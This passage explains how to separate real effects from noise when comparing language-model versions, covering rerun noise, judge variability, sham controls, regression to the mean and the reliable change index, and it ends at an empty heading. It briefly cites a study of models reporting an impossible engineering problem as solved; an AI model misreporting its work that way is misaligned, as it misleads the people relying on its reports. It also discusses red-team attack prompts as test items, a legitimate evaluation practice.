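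Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, separated several of these technical sources. They used Clef-flash and Clef, two "decision models" from the company Cloudflare, which choose one option from a fixed list, such as the purpose of a bank customer's message. The models always return the option with the highest probability, so sampling plays no part. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the same 2,400 decisions while changing one thing at a time. An engine is the program that loads a model and answers requests, and a kernel is a low-level routine that carries out one kind of calculation on the chip. For comparison, they also compressed the models by storing their weights, normally 16-bit numbers, in 8 or 4 bits. The table gives the number of decisions that changed:

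| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp engine | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM engine | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit compression | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit compression | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The kernel row is a problem for anyone repeating an evaluation, because the software library chose the kernel based on which other packages were installed, and the version used here didn't report which one it chose. The restart rows are also a problem, because the noise depended on the engine, the model and the compression format. Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that one 8-bit format would cause no more flips than a restart, but it caused more.

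A single rerun can also understate the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit version of Clef three times, one pair of starts differed on 4 decisions and the other two pairs on 22 each. Comparing only the closest pair would have made the noise look less than a fifth as large. They recommend restarting the model more than once and reporting the largest difference.

At 4 bits, the effect of compression clearly exceeded the noise, but the average score didn't reflect most of the damage. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of Clef got six more questions wrong than the original. In total, 436 decisions went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another. The original had run on a different engine, but an engine change alone altered only 156 decisions on the same questions, so it can't account for most of the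 1,000 changes.

The judge that scores the answers also adds noise. Larsen isolated part of it by looking at prompts where the model had produced identical text five times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts, so at least 9 of that model's 81 apparent flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Larsen's judge ran at its default temperature, but setting a judge's temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked ten times at temperature 0 to compare the same two answers, changed its verdict at least once on 10 of 50 prompts, though the overall winner was the same all ten times.

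Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found a much higher rate. GPT-4.1 judged two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts, giving a win, loss or tie for each prompt. On an identical second run, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100. Across three runs, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

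Close calls produce most of these flips, as the formula predicts, since 2*p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5. In Yorke's data, a rerun changed 43.4% of the verdicts that had been exact ties but 5.5% of those with the widest margin. But a judge can become more consistent without becoming better. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, reruns disagreed on only 5.6% of prompts, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

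Across these studies, the share of items that changed with no intervention ranged from zero to more than a fifth, so an evaluator can't use a noise figure from someone else's test. The rerun control has to use the same items, model, software and judge as the real comparison.

### Separating the effect from the noise

Yorke compares two sets of judging instructions by running each at least twice. To remove the noise, Yorke takes the share of verdicts that differ between the two sets and subtracts the average share that differ when the same set is rerun. For instructions that put accuracy first, 26.9% of verdicts differed from those under the default instructions. Reruns disagreed on 21.2% of verdicts for the default and 19.3% for the alternative, so the excess was 6.7 points. About three quarters of the changed verdicts could therefore be attributed to noise. The overall score moved by only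 half a point, well within its margin of error, so it did not reveal the remaining quarter.

For items with only a pass or a fail, the formula above shows that this subtraction leaves the average of (*p* − *q*)² over the items. It also shows why both versions need a rerun. Suppose an intervention raises an item's pass rate from 0.6 to 0.9. The two versions differ 42% of the time, but reruns of the original differ 48% of the time, because its pass rate is closer to 0.5. Subtracting only the original's rerun rate would give an excess of −6 points for a large improvement. The measured excess for Yorke's verdict-only instructions over the default instructions is 28.2 points if one subtracts the average of the two rerun rates, 20.5 if one subtracts only the default's and 36.0 if one subtracts only their own.

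An excess of this kind measures gross change but doesn't identify which items got worse. To identify them, the evaluator needs several runs of each item and a way to tell how many declines noise would produce. One way is to shuffle the labels. Suppose an item passed 18 of 20 runs before the intervention and 13 of 20 after it, a drop of 0.25 in its pass rate. If the intervention did nothing, "before" and "after" are arbitrary labels on 40 runs, of which 31 passed. The evaluator can split the 40 runs at random into two groups of 20, record the difference in pass rate, and repeat. For this item, 6.4% of all possible splits produce a drop of at least 0.25. A test with 1,000 items like it would show about 64 such drops if the intervention had no effect.

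Repeatedly shuffling the labels for every item and counting the apparent losses gives the label-permutation null, which is the range of counts to expect from an intervention that does nothing. The labels must stay within each item. *Relational Response Fields* (2026) follows this rule in a study of whether answers are consistent with each other, so that a model can't look better just because it got easier items.

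With only one run before the intervention and one after, shuffling the two results within each item can detect a net change but not an excess of gross change. Shuffling can turn a pass followed by a fail into the reverse, but the item still counts as a flip. The number of flips is therefore the same in every shuffle, and only the split between losses and gains varies.

Shuffling also assumes that the runs are interchangeable apart from the intervention. If all the "before" runs were on Monday and all the "after" runs on Tuesday, a server problem on Tuesday would look like an effect of the intervention. Simple reruns have the same weakness. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of several models on the same questions and found that 221 of 4,116 results changed, between 0 and 32 per model. The paper notes that two runs aren't enough to tell whether such changes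 are ordinary noise or the result of one bad session. Alternating runs with and without the intervention in the same session would largely solve this.

The evaluator also has to keep the test procedure fixed. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. It obtained all six possible rankings of the models by varying the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness and the scoring method. An evaluator who updates the test software and the model at the same time can't tell from the comparison which change caused the losses.

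### What meaningless text does to a test

A rerun control leaves the model and prompt unchanged, so it misses the effects of incidental changes that come with any real intervention. For example, a system prompt that encourages honesty also makes the input longer, and the extra length might affect the results regardless of the prompt's content. A sham intervention makes the same kind of incidental change without the meaningful content, like a sugar pill in a drug trial.

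The experiment by Zhang and colleagues with made-up words, described earlier, was in effect a large trial of a sham prompt. They wrote ten blocks of these words and ran every question twice with each block. Eight models answered questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

For each question *i*, the change Δᵢ is the pass probability with added text, averaged over the ten blocks, minus the pass probability without it. Zhang and colleagues summarize these changes in two metrics:

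instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average loss among the 10% of questions with the most negative Δᵢ

Instability is the gross change in pass probability. Noise makes both instability and the metric for the worst tenth of items come out above zero even if the text has no effect. Instability uses absolute values, which are never negative, and the worst tenth consists of the items that happened to score worst.

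To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues use only the 20 answers without added text. They draw two artificial groups from these answers, one to stand for each condition, and compute both metrics. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average, which they call the noise floor. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, this removed most of the measured instability: the noise floor was 5.3% out of 6.6%, which leaves 1.2% after rounding. For Mistral Large 3 on the same benchmark, the correction removed 12.1 of the 65.3 points that the worst tenth of the questions appeared to lose.

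After correction, instability reached 13.6% and the loss in the worst tenth reached 53.2 points. Average accuracy moved by no more than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro didn't change, but its instability was 4.3% and its worst-hit questions lost 19.7 points.

The two largest figures are weaker examples of hidden change, because the average also moved in both cases. The 13.6% comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so much of the change was improvement. The 53.2-point fall in the worst tenth comes from Mistral Large 3, whose average on GPQA fell by far less, 3.0 points.

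The corrected figures are probably slightly too low. Noise inflates the apparent loss most when there is no real loss, and the correction subtracts that full amount even when much of the loss is real. Zhang and colleagues also chose the worst tenth using half of the runs and measured its loss on the other half. This method gave a larger loss than the correction did in 31 of the 32 combinations, including 61.7 points instead of 53.2 for Mistral Large 3.

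The main figures may overstate the problem for current models, which often reason at length before they answer. The main experiment turned the models' reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting available. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work through each MMLU-Pro question step by step, its instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and the loss in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4.

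The added text harmed different questions in different models, which suggests that finding the fragile questions once, then removing them or watching them closely, won't work. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The tenth of questions harmed most in one model overlapped with the same tenth in another only slightly more than random selections would. Measurement noise can't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. Changes estimated from one half of the runs correlated at 0.73, on average, with those estimated from the other half. A true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

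The model's own uncertainty was somewhat more useful. Questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without any added text tended to change more, but this was almost no help in predicting whether its answers would get better or worse.

### A sham for each intervention

A good sham copies everything about the intervention except the part that is supposed to work. That part differs from one type of intervention to another:

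| Intervention | Matching control | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Neutral or meaningless text of equal length | Length and position of the text |
| Steering vector | Several random vectors of equal size | Size of the push |
| Fine-tuning or preference training | The same training on neutral data or shuffled labels | Amount and method of training |
| Fine-tuning or preference training | The same training with another random seed | Everything except chance in training |
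| Model update | Reruns of the old and new versions | Everything within each version |

**Prompts.** The sham prompt has to be as long as the real one because length affects which items change. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ten tokens (word fragments) of made-up words were enough to change some of GPT-5.4's answers, but those changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with the changes from 10,000 tokens. A short sham is therefore very weak evidence of which items a long system prompt would change.

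A sham prompt can also consist of ordinary instructions. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a reminder that warns the model against seeing false correlations. The control was a reminder of about the same length that told the model, for example, to consider both groups and give a clearly formatted choice. Both reminders changed internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the real one substantially increased features related to causal reasoning. This kind of control is stricter than random letters because it also accounts for the effect of getting any sensible instruction.

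Strict controls can make an apparent success disappear. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code-writing models four new attempts at each of 40 problems they had failed. One prompt contained information about the earlier errors, and a sham prompt kept the same format but removed that information. The models solved 10 problems with the real prompt and 12 with the sham. İşcan therefore requires an intervention to beat first the unchanged model and then its own sham. A difference of two problems out of 40 is too small to show that either prompt was better, and İşcan did not test whether they were equally good. But an evaluator who had compared the real prompt only with no prompt might easily have credited the error information with a gain that came from the format.

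**Steering vectors.** The simplest sham is to add a random vector of the same length as the real one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five of these. Using several matters because a single random vector may have its own effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random vector tested lowered the share of the targeted kind of output by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real vectors' effects, measured relative to the random vector, were still much larger, at 18 to 34 points.

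Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds two stricter controls. One is a vector built from the same examples as the real one, but with shuffled labels. The other is a vector that changes the model's output on unrelated prompts about as much as the real one does. Across 109 steering settings, the real vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, and each control averaged close to zero.

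That is good evidence that the direction of the vector matters, but it doesn't show how many items the controls changed. A random vector could push half the items one way and half the other and still have an average effect of zero. This matters for the counts of anti-steerable items, which include any shift away from the intended answer, however small. A random vector is as likely to shift an item away from the intended answer as towards it, so over many such vectors about half the items should count as anti-steerable. Steering with no useful content would therefore probably produce a higher figure than the 29% to 43% found for real vectors, which readers could mistake for the damage that steering does if there is no control.

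Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained each model with five seeds and measured how harmful the answers were. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores of a small Llama model trained on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

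Retraining with another seed shows how much of the change is due to chance, but separating the effect of the training data's content from the effect of training itself requires a sham dataset. İşcan built one by pairing each programming task with errors from a different task. Models trained on the real pairs solved 8 of the 40 problems, the same number as models with no extra training, and models trained on the scrambled pairs solved 10.

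In the fine-tuning study, however, even training on neutral data (ordinary instructions) made the models substantially more harmful in every case. A safety method compared only with a model trained on neutral data could therefore look protective when it had merely done less damage than the neutral training.

Suppose 20 items get worse when an evaluator reruns the original model, 50 after training on neutral data and 60 after safety training. Safety training then causes roughly 40 more losses than noise would, but only about 10 of those seem to come from the safety content. All 40 affect users of the new model, but a developer who wants to repair the method needs the figure of 10, because it shows that better safety examples would prevent few of the losses.

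Outsiders usually can't build a sham for a model update, because they don't know everything that changed. They can rerun the old and new versions, ideally in the same session, and subtract the noise as Yorke does. That is enough to show whether the update made items worse. To find out which part of the update was responsible, the developer has to train versions that leave parts out.

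## Why do the items that scored best tend to look worse afterwards?

In a rerun control, gains and losses nearly cancel across the whole test, but not among items selected for especially high or low first scores. An item's score depends partly on its pass probability and partly on luck. Items with very high scores were often lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next set of runs, so their scores tend to fall. Items with very low scores tend to rise for the same reason. This is regression to the mean, and it happens even without an intervention.

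Suppose a model has a pass probability of 0.8 on each of 1,000 items, and an evaluator runs every item ten times and then ten times more:

| Passes in the first ten runs | Number of items | Average passes in the next ten | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 8 | −2 |
| 9 | 268 | 8 | −1 |
| 8 | 302 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 201 | 8 | +1 |
| 6 | 88 | 8 | +2 |
| 5 or fewer | 33 | 8 | +3.2 |

The model is the same in both sets of runs, yet 62% of the items with perfect scores lose at least two passes in the second set, and none can gain any. If the evaluator had made a harmless change between the two sets, it would seem to have made the model worse on the items that scored best and better on those that scored worst.

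The effect is stronger with one run per item. The model fails about 200 of the 1,000 items on the first run and passes 160 of those on the second. If the evaluator adds a system prompt that has no effect and retests only the failures, the prompt seems to repair 80% of them. Another 160 items that passed the first time would now fail, but the evaluator doesn't rerun them.

### How far scores fall back

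On real tests, some items are harder than others, so low scores are only partly bad luck. If nothing has changed between the two measurements, the expected second score is

expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average)

Reliability is again the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, here between items. When every item has a pass probability of 0.8, there are no true differences, so the reliability is 0 and an item's expected second score is the average, whatever its first score was. When the reliability is 1, luck plays no part and the scores stay the same. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a group selected by its first scores.

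With one run per item, the reliability is the data variance divided by the total variance. The three tests compared earlier all averaged 90%, but their reliabilities are 0, 0.44 and 1. A failed item has a first score of 0, so by the formula, 90%, 50% and 0% of the failures, respectively, would pass on a second run. On the U-shaped curve that Wang found for real benchmarks, the reliability is 0.5 and 45% of failures would pass. Using ten runs per item cuts the prediction variance to a tenth, which raises that reliability from 0.5 to 0.91.

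Results from *Humanity's First Exam* show how much this varies between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 31.3% of single tries, but its chance of failing a prompt four times in a row averaged only 16.4%, so after 48% of its failures it would pass at least one of the next three tries. The two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are 2.2% and 2.1%, so only about one failure in twenty would be followed by a pass. An evaluator who retests failures will therefore see many spurious repairs with the weaker model and very few with the stronger one.

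### Tests built from failures

Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers, record the prompts that worked, and a developer may then use those prompts to test the next version of the model. Suppose red-teamers try 10,000 prompts once each. On 9,900 of them the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and on the other 100 it does so 80% of the time. The red-teamers will find about 99 + 80 = 179 successful attacks. If they try those attacks again on the same model, only about 65 will succeed. A patch that did nothing would therefore seem to block 64% of the known attacks. The 99 weaker attacks still matter, because an attacker can try more than once, but one failed retry is very poor evidence that a patch worked.

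A test like this also hides damage. Every item in it has already failed, so almost none can be recorded as getting worse, and nobody measures what the patch does to other prompts. A test of only the items that the old version passed has the opposite bias. In the example with 1,000 items, a fifth of the passed items would fail on the next run even if the model were unchanged.

*Humanity's First Exam* describes how its questions were chosen using model failures. A candidate question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a loose filter. If all five models answer a question correctly 97% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Nearly half of such questions would get in because of errors that rarely recur.

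The creators handled this well on the whole. They took their scores from new runs, so the errors that had got a question into the test didn't count against any model. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 were released after the questions had been written. The paper also states that the questions target models' blind spots and are not a fair sample of everyday use. But the evaluated models had some influence on the final selection, because the creators used their answers in the last quality check and in choosing which variant of each question to drop. If the check had flagged no variant, the creators dropped a redundant one with the highest pass rate, which makes the test slightly harder.

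New runs remove the luck from the selection, but the questions still aren't equally fair to every model. GPT-5.5, one of the five models used to choose the questions, passed 84.5% of the tries in the new runs, while GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't used to choose them, passed 96.8%. Some questions got in because of GPT-5.5's real weaknesses and none because of GPT-6 Astra's, so the gap is probably larger than the real progress between them. The paper lists GPT-5.5 separately, among older models included for reference.

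Selecting the questions a model failed also selects faulty questions. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong every time, and its score on that question won't regress toward the mean. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks. *Humanity's First Exam* removed 115 of 251 question families during its own check, for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. So a failure that persists over many reruns is not bad luck, but the question may be at fault rather than the model.

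### Groups chosen after seeing the results

An evaluator can make the same mistake without building a new test, by singling out a group of items that did unusually well or badly. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes an attempt to combine several coding models by sending each task to the model that seemed stronger in that programming language. Early results suggested that one model was better at Rust and another at Python. But the same model, run on two engines, solved 17 of 30 Rust exercises in one run and 20 in the other. The apparent strengths disappeared in repeat runs, and the researchers dropped the plan.

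Experimental psychologists face this problem too. In studies of unconscious thinking, researchers sometimes select the participants who scored low on a test of awareness and treat them as unaware. *Regressive research* uses simulated data to show that this is a mistake, because some of those participants were unlucky on the test and were more aware than their scores indicated.

A good check on such findings is to measure again, following a plan made before anyone sees the new results. The gaps between model versions in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) came from a single run of each older model, so the researchers ran a second round. They fixed its plan before making its first call, and began it about a day after the first round.

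### The mild cases that got worse

Australia's Better Access scheme pays for psychotherapy through the national health insurer. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing...* (Allison, Looi and colleagues, 2023) examines the official evaluation of the scheme. In the evaluation's largest set of clinical records, 10% to 20% of 86,121 courses of treatment ended in deterioration. Deterioration was most common in the mildest cases and least common in the most severe. A separate analysis of population surveys also found that people who started with better mental health were more likely to get worse.

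Allison and colleagues conclude that the scheme should prioritise severe cases, partly to reduce the risk to patients. They list regression to the mean as one possible reason for the improvements, but attribute the deterioration to features of the treatment and to outside events. Yet regression would produce both the improvements and the deterioration.

Suppose therapy helps every patient by exactly half a standard deviation (SD), and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The evaluation counted a change as significant at an effect size of 0.3, or roughly 0.3 SDs. Consider a mild case that starts 1 SD below the average symptom score and a severe case that starts 1 SD above it:

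| | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change from regression | +0.2 SD | −0.2 SD |
| Expected change from therapy | −0.5 SD | −0.5 SD |
| Expected total change | −0.3 SD | −0.7 SD |
| Chance of appearing to deteriorate | 16% | 5% |

The second scores vary around their expected values with an SD of 0.6, which gives the percentages in the last row. Mild cases appear to deteriorate three times as often as severe ones, even though therapy helped everyone equally. Without an untreated group of equally mild cases, this pattern can't support treating fewer of them, though it also doesn't rule out that the Australian therapists harmed some patients.

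*Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months* gives a more extreme example, from patients with dust-mite allergy. The mildest group's scores got 156% worse on average, while the most severe group's improved by 37%. The slope of the last score on the first, which takes the place of reliability in the formula above, was only 0.05, so the first score barely predicted the last. Part of the 156% also comes from dividing by very small starting scores.

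### Floors and ceilings

The official evaluation of Better Access attributed the results to severe cases having more room to improve. This is a floor effect, because a patient with almost no symptoms can't lose many. At the other end of the scale, an item that always passes can't improve, which is a ceiling effect.

Floors and ceilings produce a pattern much like regression to the mean, but the changes can be real. Take 100 items with a pass probability of 1.0 and another 100 at 0.5. An intervention pushes half of each group up by 0.2 and half down by 0.2. The middle group's average stays at 0.5. In the top group, 50 items fall to 0.8 and the other 50 can't rise, so the average drops to 0.9. These losses would remain after a thousand runs per item, whereas regression to the mean shrinks as the number of runs grows. Both effects may have contributed to Cacioli's finding that low-scoring items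 mostly improved after a model update and high-scoring ones mostly declined.

A model can also look stable because its score is already near the floor. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text hardly changed GPT-4.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model got only 3.8% of those questions right to begin with, so its score could not fall much.

### Ways to correct for it

The most dependable remedy is to choose items on one set of runs and measure them on another. Suppose an evaluator finds 200 failures in the test where every item has a pass probability of 0.8. The evaluator sets aside the original results and tests those 200 items twice more, once with the intervention and once without it. If 170 pass with it and 160 without it, the intervention seems to have repaired 10 items, not 170. The run without the intervention acts as a control group selected in the same way. *Assessing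 regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends a similar comparison for medical programmes, using either a control group or a period when no programme was running.

This requires an extra run of every selected item, and the answer is less certain because both counts are noisy. The difference of 10 has a standard error of about 7.6, so it could easily be due to chance. A clinic can't rerun a patient, but for pain trials *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests assessing patients repeatedly before treatment, because someone who enters a trial during a flare-up may improve more for that reason alone.

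To measure how badly the worst-hit items declined, the evaluator needs to split the runs with the intervention too. Zhang and colleagues did this in the split-half check mentioned earlier. They used one half to select the items and the other to measure the decline, then swapped the halves, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the apparent loss in the worst tenth was 20.6 points when they used the same runs for both steps, but 12.0 points with the split. More than 40% of the apparent loss came from the selection.

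Choosing the worst questions from only half the runs is less accurate than using all of them. The 12.0 points is a fair estimate of the loss on the chosen questions, but the truly worst tenth must have lost at least as much. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 18.4 points, even with 40 runs per question.

Shrinkage needs no further runs. The evaluator replaces each item's score with the expected second score from the formula above. On a test with an average of 90% and a reliability of 0.91, an item that passed 5 of 10 runs gets an estimate of 0.54, and one that passed none gets 0.08. These estimates are accurate on average but can mislead about individual items. For example, an item that the model always fails would get an estimated pass rate of 8%. The evaluator should at least shrink jailbreak attempts towards the average for jailbreak attempts, rather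 than towards an average that includes ordinary questions. Shrunken scores also vary less than the true pass probabilities, so counting the scores below some threshold will usually underestimate how many items are truly below it.

An evaluator can also avoid choosing test items based on results. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which tests whether small models learn from a failed action, gives every model the same items, made by altering correct actions by a fixed rule. Using each model's own mistakes would have given every model a different test, because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes. However, the artificial mistakes may differ from the ones models really make.

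### Correcting the reliable change index

The ordinary reliable change index (RCI) doesn't account for regression to the mean, because it compares every patient's change with zero. Regression-based versions compare each patient's change with the change expected from their first score. The researcher fits a line to the scores of people who took the test twice without treatment, uses it to predict each patient's second score, and divides the difference between the actual and predicted scores by the typical size of that difference.

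For example, in a group with a mean PHQ-9 score of 14, an SD of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84, one patient goes from 8 to 14 and another from 20 to 26. Both have an RCI of 1.97, so both count as reliably worse. The regression line predicts second scores of 9.0 and 19.0, with a typical error of 2.93. This gives a regression-based index of 1.72 for the first patient and 2.38 for the second, so only the second still counts as worse.

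Statisticians have also argued over how to calculate the error term in the index. Hinton-Bayre (2004) compared two of the formulas on 43 athletes who took three tests twice within two weeks, when no real change was expected beyond the effect of practice. The error terms differed by at most 3.6%, and the formulas gave different results for only two athletes, both on the same test. A regression-based version had a clearly smaller error term where regression was strongest, but it flagged about as many athletes as the others.

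Another correction, the Hageman-Arrindell method, pulls each patient's change towards the average change of the group:

index = (*R* × patient's change + (1 − *R*) × average change) / (√*R* × standard error of the difference)

Here *R* is the reliability of the change scores. If *R* is 1, the result is the ordinary index. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, recommend this method, the Hageman-Arrindell method, which one of them, Willem Arrindell, helped to devise. They simulated people who had not changed, and only this method kept false alarms acceptably low. With normally distributed scores and samples of 25, the ordinary index wrongly flagged 14% to 30% of them.

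Those rates look too high. The simulated questionnaires had ten equally good questions, and the two total scores correlated at 0.8. If both sets of scores had the same spread, the ordinary index should flag only about 3% to 15% of people at the study's cut-off of 1.65. Leaving out the √2, as the 1984 formula did, would raise that to 13% to 31%. The simulation may therefore have repeated the 1984 error, which would make the ordinary index look worse than it is.

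A more serious problem with the Hageman-Arrindell method is that it can undercount harm when the group improves on average. Suppose the average improvement is 3 points on the PHQ-9 and *R* is 0.5. The index for a patient who gets 6 points worse is now only 0.70. A patient would have to get about 11.5 points worse to count as reliably worse, but only 5.5 points better to count as reliably better. This asymmetry is reasonable if patients' true changes follow a single bell curve centred on the average. But if therapy harms a small separate group of patients, the method will miss many of them.

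## Can the reliable change index be used on a language model?

In April 2026, Cacioli applied the reliable change index to language models, treating each test item as a patient and repeated runs as repeated measurements. The items were 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Four small open models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 80,000 answers. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters each) represented a minor update, and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen 3 (8 billion) represented a change of generation.

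Each item's score was the share of its ten answers that were right. To estimate reliability, Cacioli randomly split each item's runs into two sets of five and measured how closely the two sets agreed across items. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction, converts that agreement into the reliability of all ten runs. Cacioli repeated the split 1,000 times and took the median, then used the clinical formulas to calculate the standard error of the difference, with a separate error of measurement for each version.

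| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Reliability, old and new | 0.973 and 0.966 | 0.988 and 0.996 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Smallest reliable change | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Items reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Items reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The averages rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points, but more than a tenth of the items got reliably worse. Many of the reliable changes were very large, with a median shift of 0.5 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen.

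Cacioli's abstract gives much higher rates of decline, 28% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. These rates exclude items at the floor or ceiling in both versions, which made up 52% of the test for Llama and 67% for Qwen. This rule is flawed because it selects items partly by their result. It excludes an item that stayed at 0 out of 10 but keeps one that went from 0 to 1. Of the 952 items left for Llama, 382 started at 0 or 10 out of 10 and were kept only because the new version scored differently. For Qwen, it was 368 of 652. The percentages for the whole test are therefore the ones to use.

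The exclusion rule also exaggerates the finding that low-scoring items mostly improved and high-scoring ones mostly got worse, because every remaining item that started at 0 must have risen. In the Llama pair, 163 of the lowest-scoring items improved and none got worse, while 105 of the highest-scoring ones got worse and none improved. Regression to the mean also contributes to this pattern, as Cacioli acknowledges, and so do floors and ceilings.

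Cacioli argues that regression can't fully explain the results, because Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, and regression should affect all subjects alike. The argument is reasonable, but the supporting test is weaker than it looks. It compared the four subjects on three outcomes (better, worse, no change), so it could be significant just because items in some subjects changed more often, in both directions.

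For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with greedy runs, one per version at temperature 0. Of the 425 items that had reliably changed according to the index, 179 (42%) showed no change in the greedy results. Of the 329 items whose greedy result flipped, the index classed 83 (25%) as unchanged. The abstract wrongly describes this second figure as 25% of unchanged items. It is 25% of the flips and only about 5% of the unchanged items. Both figures treat the index as the truth, but a greedy run measures something slightly different, whether the model's most likely answer is right. If an item's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the most likely answer may still be right, though users who get sampled answers will see four times as many failures.

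### One average error for very uneven items

Scores from ten runs move in steps of 0.1. The thresholds of 0.167 and 0.107 therefore come to the same thing: an item has reliably changed if its score differs by at least 0.2, or two answers in ten. If nothing has changed, the index should flag an item about 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives the actual chance for an item with the same pass probability in both versions:

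| Pass probability | Standard error of the difference | Chance of differing by 0.2 or more | Chance of differing by 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.205 | 46% | 22% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.134 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.097 | 11% | 1% |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

An unchanged item in the middle of the scale has an even chance of counting as reliably changed, because its real standard error is 0.224 but the index uses 0.085 or 0.055.

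The cause is that the index averages the error over all items, and items that always pass or always fail add no noise to that average. Take 1,000 items with a pass probability of 0.5. On their own they give a standard error of 0.224 and a smallest reliable change of 0.44, so an item has to change by five answers in ten to be flagged, which noise alone produces 4% of the time. Now add 9,000 items that the model always passes or always fails. The standard error drops to 0.071 and the smallest reliable change to 0.14, so a change of two answers is enough. The index now flags half of the original 1,000 items, even though they are as noisy as before. Because that is only about 500 of the 10,000 items, or 5%, an evaluator who checked only the overall rate would conclude that the index was working as intended.

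Clinical researchers know this problem. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) describes earlier simulations in which a constant error produced too many false alarms near the middle of the scale and too few at the ends. Clinical researchers address this with item response theory, which models each answer to a questionnaire and estimates a separate error for every score. *Identifying meaningful change on PROMIS short forms in cancer patients* (Lee, Peipert and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on more than 1,000 patients. On the anxiety scale, the error of a single score ranged from 1.8 to 5.5 points. By the study's one-sided criterion, the smallest reliable change would be about 4 points for patients whose anxiety the scale measures best and about 13 for those it measures worst, compared with about 7 for everyone under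 a constant error. Even so, the two approaches agreed on 80% to 98% of patients, depending on the symptom. A constant error is less suitable for a language model test, because the errors of pass rates can fall to zero, while those of questionnaire scores vary by a factor of about three.

Cacioli lists the single error as a limitation but suggests that it is conservative, because calculating a separate error for each band of difficulty flagged even more items. That comparison doesn't show the method is conservative, because a conservative method rarely flags items that haven't changed, and the table shows false-alarm rates of up to 50%. The extra items probably come from the easiest and hardest bands, where the calculated error is so close to zero that one different answer can count as a reliable change.

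### How many of the declines were noise?

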